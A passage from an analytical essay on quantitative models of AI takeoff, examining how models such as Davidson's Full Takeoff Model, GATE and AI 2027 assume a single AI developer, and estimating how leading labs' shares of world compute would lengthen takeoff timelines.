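# The single-developer assumption in quantitative models of AI takeoff

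## What a takeoff model calculates

A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much of the AI research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest part of cognitive work to surpassing humans at nearly all of it. The output is usually a date or a duration. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave a median of 3.6 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

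Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to care about the number. One is that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. This argument involves several competing actors, but the equations used to calculate the number mostly include only one.

### Compute and effective compute

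An AI developer uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to create a model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test ideas and never become products. Inference compute is used to run finished models for customers or for the developer's own research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Research probably used little inference until coding agents arrived, but OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its research spending now goes to this inference.

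During takeoff, AI models running on inference compute do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many human researchers these models could match. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a human up to a working day. That gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be up to ten times higher or lower. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

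Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a unit of compute yields given current algorithms, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by S. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation, S doubles, and so does effective compute, without any new chips. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimates of yearly progress they collect range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model.

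### The law of research progress

Most takeoff models take their central equation from growth economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy, and economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set it out in the form that matters here. For software efficiency it reads:

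growth rate of S = δ × R^λ × S^(−β)

The left side is the proportional change in S per year. R is research input, the number of researchers (or their AI equivalents) working at a given moment. The constant δ converts that input into a yearly rate, so a higher δ speeds up the path without changing its shape.

The congestion parameter λ, which is at most 1, sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

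β measures how fast further improvements get harder. At a β of 0.4, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve by about 24%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers two examples of gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery a second time.

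While humans do the research, a constant staff therefore produces slower and slower growth in S. For S to grow at a steady rate, R has to keep growing, and λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S. S then grows at λ/β times the rate of R. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 1.25, each doubling of research input eventually produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

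Economists can also use the rearrangement to estimate r roughly, by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research input to be tripling each year, which puts r at about 1. Measuring λ and β separately is much harder, because when input and output both grow exponentially, the data can only be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β. Erdil and colleagues found that in American productivity figures from 1948 to 2014, the two series move so closely together that 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the separate parameters as three would.

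Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines r as 1/β rather than λ/β, so its values match those given here only when λ is 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, for example, Davidson's r is 2.5 and the r used here is 1.25.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research. The workforce is then whatever the available chips can run, so R equals compute (C) times software efficiency (S). Putting C × S in place of R gives:

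growth rate of S = δ × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, S grows at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, S keeps growing but at a declining rate. δ and C affect how fast S grows at a given level, but not whether that growth accelerates.

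If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.25. The exponent λ − β is 0.1, so each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. This value of r is conventional. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, also has an r of 1.25, with defaults of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32.

The table compares this case with three others. These are illustrative calculations, not forecasts. In each, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvement in training that Chan and colleagues use.

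| Case | λ | β | r | Each doubling of S, against the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 7% shorter | about 60 months |
| Same r, no congestion | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% shorter | about 31 months |
| Averages used by Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | about 17 months |
| r below 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | never |

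The first two rows have the same r, yet one reaches the tenfold mark in half the time of the other. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. This is a problem because λ and β are hard to estimate separately from the data. The third row's λ of 1.40 is also above the ceiling of 1 that congestion implies. Taken literally, it would mean that researchers who work in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 while holding r at 1.39 lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

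An r above 1 need not speed up progress dramatically, either. In the worked case, S has to rise ten-billion-fold before progress runs ten times as fast. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, guesses that software could improve by about 12 factors of ten before it meets physical limits. The worked case would use up ten of them. However, every row starts from today's pace and so leaves out the jump in R when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones.

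I don't think the evidence settles whether r is above or below 1, and the researchers who produced the estimates don't claim that it does. For three subfields of AI research, Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals that reach from 0.38 to 3.2. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for the efficiency of AI research labour, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The data come from years when compute grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. If so, r would be lower once the number of chips stops growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true value could be higher.

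The step from S to workforce is also open to objection. Writing R as C × S treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of researchers. That holds if S measures how efficiently a model runs, since the same chips can then run twice as many copies. But existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and improving that yields a more capable model instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to training efficiency, and call this assumption potentially questionable.

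Tadepalli objects to it more directly, because under the standard equation enough first-year computer science students could outdo the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both must improve fast enough for progress to accelerate without limit, which happens in 49% of his simulations. A fixed stock of chips could also stall the loop, however many AI researchers it runs, if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on this point.

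### Software, chips and the whole economy

The discussion so far has assumed a software-only takeoff, in which the number of chips stays constant and AI improves its own algorithms without anything else having to change. Forethought distinguishes two further feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, doing the work of research departments at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the other, AI and robots produce more chips, which involves mining, construction and running factories, and so draws on much of the industrial economy.

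The loops differ in their delays and in how likely they are to accelerate. Training a new leading model takes about three months, fitting new technology into existing chip factories takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Setting aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for those two plus chip production. These are rough judgements, but their ordering follows from the equation, because the growth rate can rise even with r below 1 when C grows as well as S.

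A software-only takeoff would concentrate power most, with whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly in one company. A takeoff that needs better chips would give a share to countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A takeoff that needs the whole economy would spread power most widely, including to places that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

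Income creates another feedback loop, in which more capable AI brings in more income, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop and note that income in their model can represent either the output of an entire economy or the revenue of a single AI firm. The equations are the same in both cases, but the quantities differ because a firm can buy chips that a rival would otherwise have bought, which the world as a whole cannot do.

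The measurements have the same ambiguity. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could estimate r for computer chess by counting either the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count can grow far faster, and faster growth in the input means a lower r for the same progress. The calculation by Chan and colleagues mixes the two scales. Its returns to research are based on counts of everyone who published in a subfield, while its estimate of the AI workforce is based on OpenAI's chips alone.

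If a single developer did all the world's AI research, the two scales would coincide. With several developers, each has its own chips and researchers and learns only some of what the others find, so it matters whose R and whose compute are in the equation.

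## Where existing models place the single developer

Modellers have taken two approaches to deciding whose research and compute to count. Some add up all the AI compute and research in the world and run the equations as if one actor, the aggregate developer, held all of it. Others model only the leading developer, the organisation with the most capable AI at a given time.

The equation for software progress differs by one factor between the aggregate developer and a leading developer. The aggregate developer's AI workforce is C × S, where C is the world's compute. A leading developer uses only a fraction s of the world's operational AI computing power, called its compute share, so its workforce is s × C × S. Its own research therefore improves S at s^λ times the aggregate developer's rate. With illustrative values of s = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, the leader would improve S half as fast. Progress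 would still accelerate for both under the same condition, r > 1.

Neither version describes a real developer. The aggregate developer is the only laboratory, so it never has to wait for another's result or rediscover it. The leading developer, when modeled alone, never learns from anyone else. The best-known model mixes the two versions.

### One training run and the world's compute

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of Davidson's model (2023) is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three describe the whole world. The largest training run, which determines what AI can do, is the only quantity in the model that belongs to a single project.

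A year in the model starts with world output. The world spends some fraction of it on chips, and these join the chips it already has. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets out the arithmetic roughly like this:

world compute next year = world compute this year + (world output × fraction spent on compute × compute per dollar)

compute in the largest training run = world compute × fraction used on that run

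Multiplying the second line by S gives the effective compute of the largest run, and this determines which cognitive tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of these tasks, and a run equivalent to 10^36 produces AI that can do all of them.

Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace every human who does it, and for this the model again uses world totals. Davidson calculates how many human-level AIs could run by dividing the world's computing speed by the speed that one of them needs. His best guesses give about 10 trillion by the time anyone first trains such an AI. In the model, therefore, one project trains the AI and everybody's chips can run it, with no price, licence or delay.

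Software research works the same way. The model counts human researchers as a world total, which grows by about 20% a year, and by 25% a year after what Davidson calls "wake up", when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth. This happens everywhere at once, when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. AI researchers then join the human ones, running on up to about 20% of the world's compute. All of them work on a single S, which applies both to the largest training run and to every chip that runs AI. Everyone has the results by the next time step, so no developer can be ahead of another in algorithms.

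The error from using a single S depends on how fast S is growing. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report, gives median doubling times from his simulations in its summary. Five years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, software doubles every 2.4 years, so a developer whose algorithms are six months out of date is about 15% behind. One year before full automation, software doubles every 0.2 years, and the same lag puts the developer behind by a factor of nearly six. (These comparisons are illustrative calculations from the medians.) At the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use, a doubling every 4.5 months, the factor is 2.5. A single S is therefore a fair approximation while progress is slow but a poor one during takeoff, the period the model is meant to describe.

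Dividing the AI workforce among developers might matter less than dividing the compute for experiments. If 20% of those 10 trillion AIs worked on software, a developer with a tenth of the world's compute would still have 200 billion of them, compared with the tens of thousands of people who do such research now. Compute for experiments is scarcer. In the model, it plays the role in software research that machines and equipment play in the rest of the economy, and too little of it can hold back progress however many researchers there are. If ten laboratories each use a tenth of the world's chips to run the same experiment, the world total includes the compute for all ten runs, but together they teach no more than one run would.

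The single-developer assumption is separate from the question of whether advanced AI will be one system or many, because one company can own many AIs. Davidson tried not to take a strong view on that question, and thinks his model fits best with many specialised AIs that each do different tasks.

### The growing slice for the largest run

In the Full Takeoff Model, the fraction of the world's compute that goes to the largest run grows over time, and this growth accounts for a good part of the projected speed. Davidson estimated that the fraction could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times from its level when he wrote, but only 10 to 100 times if the growth started in 2030. A few years after wake-up, a single run uses about 10% of the world's compute.

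Open Philanthropy's summary includes a simplified calculation that leaves out any help from AI systems doing research. Davidson's best guess is that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Using a larger share of the world's chips provides a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from more spending on chips, better chips and better software, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. The full transition therefore takes about eight years.

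If rivals also want those chips and the leading project's share never grows, the same numbers give a longer timeline. As an illustration, progress through all four factors of ten would then run at 0.4 factors a year, so closing the gap would take ten years. The change is proportionally larger when the gap is smaller. For a gap of a factor of 100, Davidson gets two to three years, while a constant share gives five.

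This matters most for the model's fastest results. Davidson attributes the takeoffs of less than a year in his simulations mostly to the possibility that AI is already doing a lot of AI research when the period starts, and to a small gap combined with plenty of room to increase the project's share of the world's chips. So some of the most alarming outcomes depend on one project rapidly acquiring a much larger share, in a model where nobody else is trying to buy chips.

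By the estimate given earlier, final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, a developer whose largest run took 10% of the world's compute would need research compute equal to the world's entire supply. It could move compute from experiments to training, but its research would suffer somewhat. However, Davidson's total does not separate AI chips from other chips, which he considers a weakness of the model, so 10% of that total is more than 10% of the world's AI compute.

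One open question in the *Takeoff speeds report* is how anyone would, in practice, use 30% of the world's computing speed in one training run. Davidson asks how much existing capacity a developer could rent, and how much new production it could buy "without being blocked". The answers would depend on who else is bidding and who might do the blocking, so these questions are the closest the calculation comes to including a rival.

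### What the limitations and reviews leave out

The Open Philanthropy summary lists the model's main limitations twice. Davidson says the model omits data and training environments as inputs, omits delays in deploying AI, and assumes that capabilities improve smoothly. He also says it does not model actors' incentives to invest, and calls his substitute "hacky". Neither list mentions that several developers might divide the compute or keep their results from each other. The omission is surprising because the report gives concentration of power as one reason to care about takeoff speed.

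The reviewers also mostly missed the single-developer assumption. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer ranks nine pages of objections by severity. The serious ones concern the evidence for the size of the gap, the option of letting a model think for longer instead of training a bigger one, and how hardware and software combine. None of the objections concerns the number of developers, though two of them become more pressing when there is more than one.

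The first concerns effective compute. Davidson multiplies compute by S, so a better algorithm multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor. The reviewer thinks better algorithms help more at larger scale, and cites a 2021 comparison of two speech-model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which today's language models also use. The transformer's advantage grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.18. The reviewer worries that Davidson's model underestimates future progress. The same exponent also implies that a developer with ten times a rival's compute gets about 1.5 times as large a multiplier from the same idea (an illustrative calculation). If this holds for other advances, a single S would be wrong even if every laboratory published everything. This evidence comes from only one change of design, though, and the reviewer doesn't claim that it shows more.

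The other objection is that growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between making an advance and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer has in mind the time businesses need to rearrange their work, and asks Davidson either to argue that this delay will vanish or to include it in the model. The aggregate developer faces a further delay, because a result found in one laboratory has to reach all the others. A leading developer that uses only its own results avoids this further delay, so it could keep accelerating when the world as a whole could not.

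The reviewer also wouldn't be shocked if some new trick took AI rapidly "over the finish line" within a few years, because chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning) had already produced a sudden improvement. In the Full Takeoff Model, such a trick would raise S for the whole world, so whoever found it first would gain no lead.

Several developers come up in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which argues for a much larger penalty on parallel research than the model's default and touches on whether secretive, competing companies and countries duplicate more work than usual. Davidson's position is that historical data already include such duplication. He ranks the penalty third among the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, behind the compute needed to train human-level AI and the size of the gap. The ranking does not include the number of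 developers because the model has no parameter for it.

### A planner in place of competing firms

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand. *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), from the research institute Epoch AI, instead derives investment from a decision. Epoch therefore has to specify who decides, and it chooses a benevolent social planner.

The planner, a standard device in economics, controls the whole economy's resources and chooses how much to consume and save. It also divides investment between AI chips, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. It aims to maximise the value today of everything a representative household will ever consume. More AI investment produces more effective compute, which automates more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. In the basic version, the planner foresees all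 of this perfectly but pays extra to build up chips or factories quickly.

*GATE* has the aggregate developer in its purest form. The Full Takeoff Model includes a largest training run, which some project must carry out, whereas *GATE* has no firms. Its planner never bids against anyone for chips or funds the same research twice by accident, and it counts every benefit of a research project to society, including those that a private company could not charge for.

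Epoch says it made this choice to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", particularly in the markets that develop and deploy AI. It leaves different structures for the markets in effective compute and research ideas to later work. The number of developers matters most in these two markets, because the first determines how rivals divide the chips and the second determines whether they get each other's results.

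An optional extension models one consequence of having separate firms. When a laboratory's discoveries also help its competitors, the laboratory gains less from them than society does, so it tends to spend too little on research. Users can represent this by making the planner "myopic" and choosing how far the benefit it considers falls short of the benefit to society. The extension changes how much research takes place, but it does not divide the chips or create a follower with older algorithms. Even a myopic planner can immediately use every result it pays for.

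The section of the model that turns AI spending into effective compute is self-contained, and Epoch suggests that other modellers could build it into their own work. A modeller could run one copy for each developer. The difficulty would be connecting the copies, because the modeller would have to specify how much of one developer's progress in algorithms carries over to another, and how quickly.

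The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does not press the point in his outside review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, for which he spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it. He praises its treatment of how automation earns money that pays for new chip factories. But he thinks the model mishandles the hardest questions about takeoff, such as how returns to software research fall as it approaches its limits and how AIs become better researchers with more training. He calls its assumptions on these questions "fatal" because, in his view, they amount to ignoring superhuman AI. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than his own median.

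Greenblatt objects that the model does not specify how much compute goes to research experiments as opposed to training and inference, when he believes experiments use the most. He does not address the number of developers, but the omission matters less with a single planner than with several developers. Compute for experiments is the resource that developers can least easily share, because a chip running one laboratory's experiment can't run another's.

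### Following the leader

Other forecasters start with an organisation. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes takeoff through a fictional company whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. The *AI Futures Model* of December 2025, updated in 2026, uses equations to track the compute and staff of one project that is trying to build human-level AI.

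There are good reasons to model the leading developer. Individual companies train AI models, so the first AI that can take over AI research will appear inside a particular project, with that project's chips and staff. A model of the leader uses quantities that correspond to real budgets and buildings. It also avoids the odd result that one company's training run instantly puts 10 trillion AI workers on everyone else's chips.

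*AI 2027* also represents the rivals to some extent by stating a lag, which indicates when the next developer would reach the same point. But the lag doesn't capture what the rivals contribute to the leader or take from it. A constant lag is also a strong claim, because a follower that stays six months behind an accelerating company has to repeat the whole acceleration six months later, and it needs either the compute or the leaked results to do so.

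Rivals' discoveries are harder to model. If the equations include only one project's compute and staff, a discovery made elsewhere has no variable of its own and can enter only through the constants, such as δ, that a modeller fits to past progress. A real leading developer has always benefited from published papers, from hiring competitors' staff and from studying their products. Its past progress includes those benefits, so a modeller who attributes all of that progress to the leader's own research credits the leader with gains that came from outside.

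Suppose, for example, that half of the leader's recent software progress came from its own research and half from outside, and that AI then multiplies its research input by 100. With a λ of 0.5, the fitted equation gives progress ten times as fast, before any allowance for problems getting harder. But if rivals have not yet automated their research, the outside half continues at its old speed, and the leader's overall progress is only 5.5 times as fast. The tenfold figure is correct if rivals automate at the same moment and just as much of their work gets out. A model that leaves out rivals can therefore still assume that they will speed up exactly as much as the leader does.

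A modeller who measured the leader's own contribution correctly but ignored everyone else's would make the opposite mistake and start with progress at half its true speed. To tell whether a leader model is too fast or too slow, one therefore has to know how the modeller fitted its constants, not just that it omits rivals.

Some models do not even specify whether they describe a single firm or something larger. The equations of Cunningham and colleagues can describe an economy, in which case they model the aggregate developer, or a firm, in which case they model one project without rivals. Davidson and Houlden's model of a software-only intelligence explosion, which Forethought published in 2025, has a single level of software, and its structure is the same whether the chips belong to a company, a country or the world.

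Whether a model's curve describes one firm or the whole world may not matter much for a question purely about speed. But readers who want to know how much power one company would gain need to know which it is. If the curve describes one firm, that firm has left everyone else behind, whereas the same curve for the whole world might mean that no firm has.

### Why modellers accept the simplification

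Models assume a single developer partly for tractability. Adding a second developer means specifying its compute, staff and algorithms, as well as a rule for what passes between each pair of developers. Epoch's worry about arbitrary market structures is reasonable, since a modeller could get almost any result by choosing the rule. Using a planner may not avoid this problem, because perfect sharing under a single owner is itself an unusual market structure.

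The data are another reason. To estimate how fast the world can add compute, Davidson looked at semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and wartime growth in munitions production. These figures exist for industries and countries. Dividing them between developers would require information on chips and experiments that companies mostly keep private, and Davidson called even the total for software research "a shaky estimate".

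World totals are also easier to forecast because, if chip factories are at full capacity, the number of new chips hardly depends on who gets them. Davidson expected chip supply to limit growth more than willingness to pay. A buyer with $100 billion to spend on AI chips at the time could not have spent it, since Nvidia's data-centre business had sold about $10 billion worth in 2022. Because higher spending may not buy more, Davidson ignores price rises and tries to count only real inputs, so doubling every researcher's salary does not count as more research. This works well for world totals but not for a single developer, which gets less compute when others outbid it.

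Perhaps the best defence of assuming a single developer is that other uncertainties are much larger. Davidson's range for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them runs from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million. The difference between having all of the world's compute and having a fifth of it is only a factor of five, so on this view adding competitors to the model would refine a detail that matters little. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but still finds it valuable as a baseline for others to criticise.

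That argument is fairly convincing when the output is the year in which AI can do all cognitive work, but it doesn't carry over to the concentration of power. A model with one actor always ends with that actor holding everything, so varying its other parameters can't show how power would be divided. Kokotajlo has acknowledged this limit in an early takeoff simulation of his own, which cannot distinguish a local takeoff, inside one project, from one distributed across many.

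| Model | Unit | Compute used | Rivals | Diffusion of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | The world, except for the largest training run | World total, with a growing fraction for one run | None | Immediate and complete |
| *GATE* | The world under one planner | World total | None, but users can add underinvestment caused by spillovers | Immediate and complete |
| *AI 2027* | A fictional leading company | The company's own | 3 to 9 months behind | Implicit in the lag |
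| *AI Futures Model* | One project | The project's own | Not tracked | Only through fitted constants |
| Davidson and Houlden | One body of software | A fixed stock | None | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | An economy or a firm | What that unit's income buys | No separate rivals | Complete for an economy, absent for a firm |

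## A leading developer's share of world compute

The example with s = 0.25 gave the leading developer a quarter of the world's AI compute for convenience, but real shares are smaller. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, and its share was about 11%. On the simplest calculation, a share of that size would make a software-only takeoff at OpenAI three to nine times as long as one run by the aggregate developer. Whether anyone should lengthen a forecast by that much depends on how the modeller fitted the equations.

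### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) divided by that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. Peak rates leave out memory, the connections between chips and how fully a developer uses its chips, so two fleets of equal size on this measure may not support the same amount of research.

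| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part |
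| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its data centres |

Each interval comes from a simulation that draws every uncertain quantity many times and keeps the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the quantities, and they vary a lot in quality. (It also has a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.)

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates how many chips that much power could run by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The disclosed figure might cover whole buildings, including cooling, which would mean fewer chips, but Epoch gives this only a 10% chance. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025, is 1.64 million chips.

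The power figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI is a competitor, not a neutral source. The figure also seems high given Anthropic's reported spending on compute, which was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have cheaper chips or may have added most of them late in the year. As a rough check, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic's models were running on a million Trainium2 chips, which is about 660,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents chips from Google and Nvidia's customers, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

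The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips internally, which neither company discloses in detail. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were operational, and that DeepMind used 46% of those. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, and DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the share used by Meta's laboratory "vibe-sy".

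### Owning, using and switching on

Shares measured by ownership are very different. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use.

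For the takeoff equations, the chips a developer uses are a better measure than the chips it owns, because its AI researchers run on whatever chips it can direct. But a developer cannot direct every chip that runs its models. Microsoft uses some of its own chips to sell access to OpenAI's models, perhaps up to a quarter as many as OpenAI itself uses, and OpenAI cannot move them to research. Epoch leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's, where they make up roughly 10%, because Anthropic pays for them.

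The world total is uncertain too. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but a chip counts as sold when the vendor delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months then pass before it runs in a data centre. In a market that triples every year, recent deliveries are always a large share of all the chips ever sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six.

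OpenAI's share is 10.9% if the total is 16 million and 14.5% if it is 12 million. The share is higher with the smaller total because the estimate for OpenAI starts from data centres already in use, so it barely depends on the delay. The five developers together used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the larger total. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, and the models of smaller developers.

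Only part of a developer's compute goes into research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research (including training) and inference for customers. Anthropic put a larger share into research. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

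This narrows the gap between the two companies. If 60% of Anthropic's compute went to research at the end of 2025, a share between those for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, it would have had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for research, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. Anthropic would then have been 18% behind OpenAI in research compute, although it was 32% behind in total compute.

### How much longer one developer takes

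A developer with share s that learns nothing from its rivals improves its software at s^λ times the aggregate developer's rate. In a software-only takeoff this multiplier stays the same however good the software gets, so the single developer needs s^(−λ) times as long for every step from one level of S to the next. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for the whole journey:

time for one developer = s^(−λ) × time for the aggregate developer

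The ratio does not depend on β, so it is the same whether progress accelerates or slows down. This result holds only if both start with the same software, the share stays constant, and both put the same fraction of their chips into research.

For OpenAI's share of 0.109, the ratio is about 3.0 if λ is 0.5, 4.4 if λ is 2/3 and 9.2 if λ is 1. A takeoff that lasts one year for the aggregate developer would last about three to nine years for OpenAI alone. The table gives the same illustrative calculation for all five developers, assuming a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

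| Developer | Share of world compute | Time ratio at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2/3 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.9% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 9.9% | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 7.4% | 3.7 | 5.7 | 13.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6.2% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 3.8% | 5.1 | 8.8 | 26.0 |

The ratio is smaller when λ is low because congestion slows a large workforce more. If λ is 0.5, the aggregate developer's researchers get in each other's way so much that losing 89% of them cuts the speed by only two-thirds.

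Better data on chips would not help much here. Across the 90% interval for OpenAI's compute, the ratio at λ = 0.5 ranges only from 2.7 to 3.6. Changing λ from 0.5 to 1 moves the ratio far more, and economists have great difficulty measuring λ separately from β, as the estimates of research returns showed.

OpenAI's 11% share is relative to an aggregate developer that can use every AI chip in the world for research, including those now used to recommend Instagram videos. OpenAI has 28% of the five developers' combined compute, and using that share lowers the ratio at λ = 0.5 to 1.9. The 28% share is the right one for estimating how much faster AI would improve if these developers worked as one. The 11% share applies when a world model, such as Davidson's, is read as if it described one company.

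### What happens if the chip supply keeps growing

The ratio s^(−λ) also overstates the difference if takeoff lasts long enough for new chips to arrive. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If this growth continues and OpenAI keeps its 10.9% share, then with λ = 0.5, a takeoff that takes the aggregate developer one year would take OpenAI 2.1 years instead of 3.0. One that takes the aggregate developer two years would take OpenAI about 3.5 years.

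The delay is at most 22 months, whatever the value of λ. After 22 months of growth at this pace, OpenAI's 10.9% would be as many chips as the whole world had at the start, so from then on it could do research at least as fast as the aggregate developer did from the beginning. Slow takeoffs are therefore less sensitive to the compute share than fast ones. In a takeoff of a few months, almost no new chips arrive and the full ratio applies.

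### When the correction disappears

Tripling the takeoff duration in any published forecast would be a mistake, because modellers fit the constant δ to past progress, and its value depends on whose research they count as the input.

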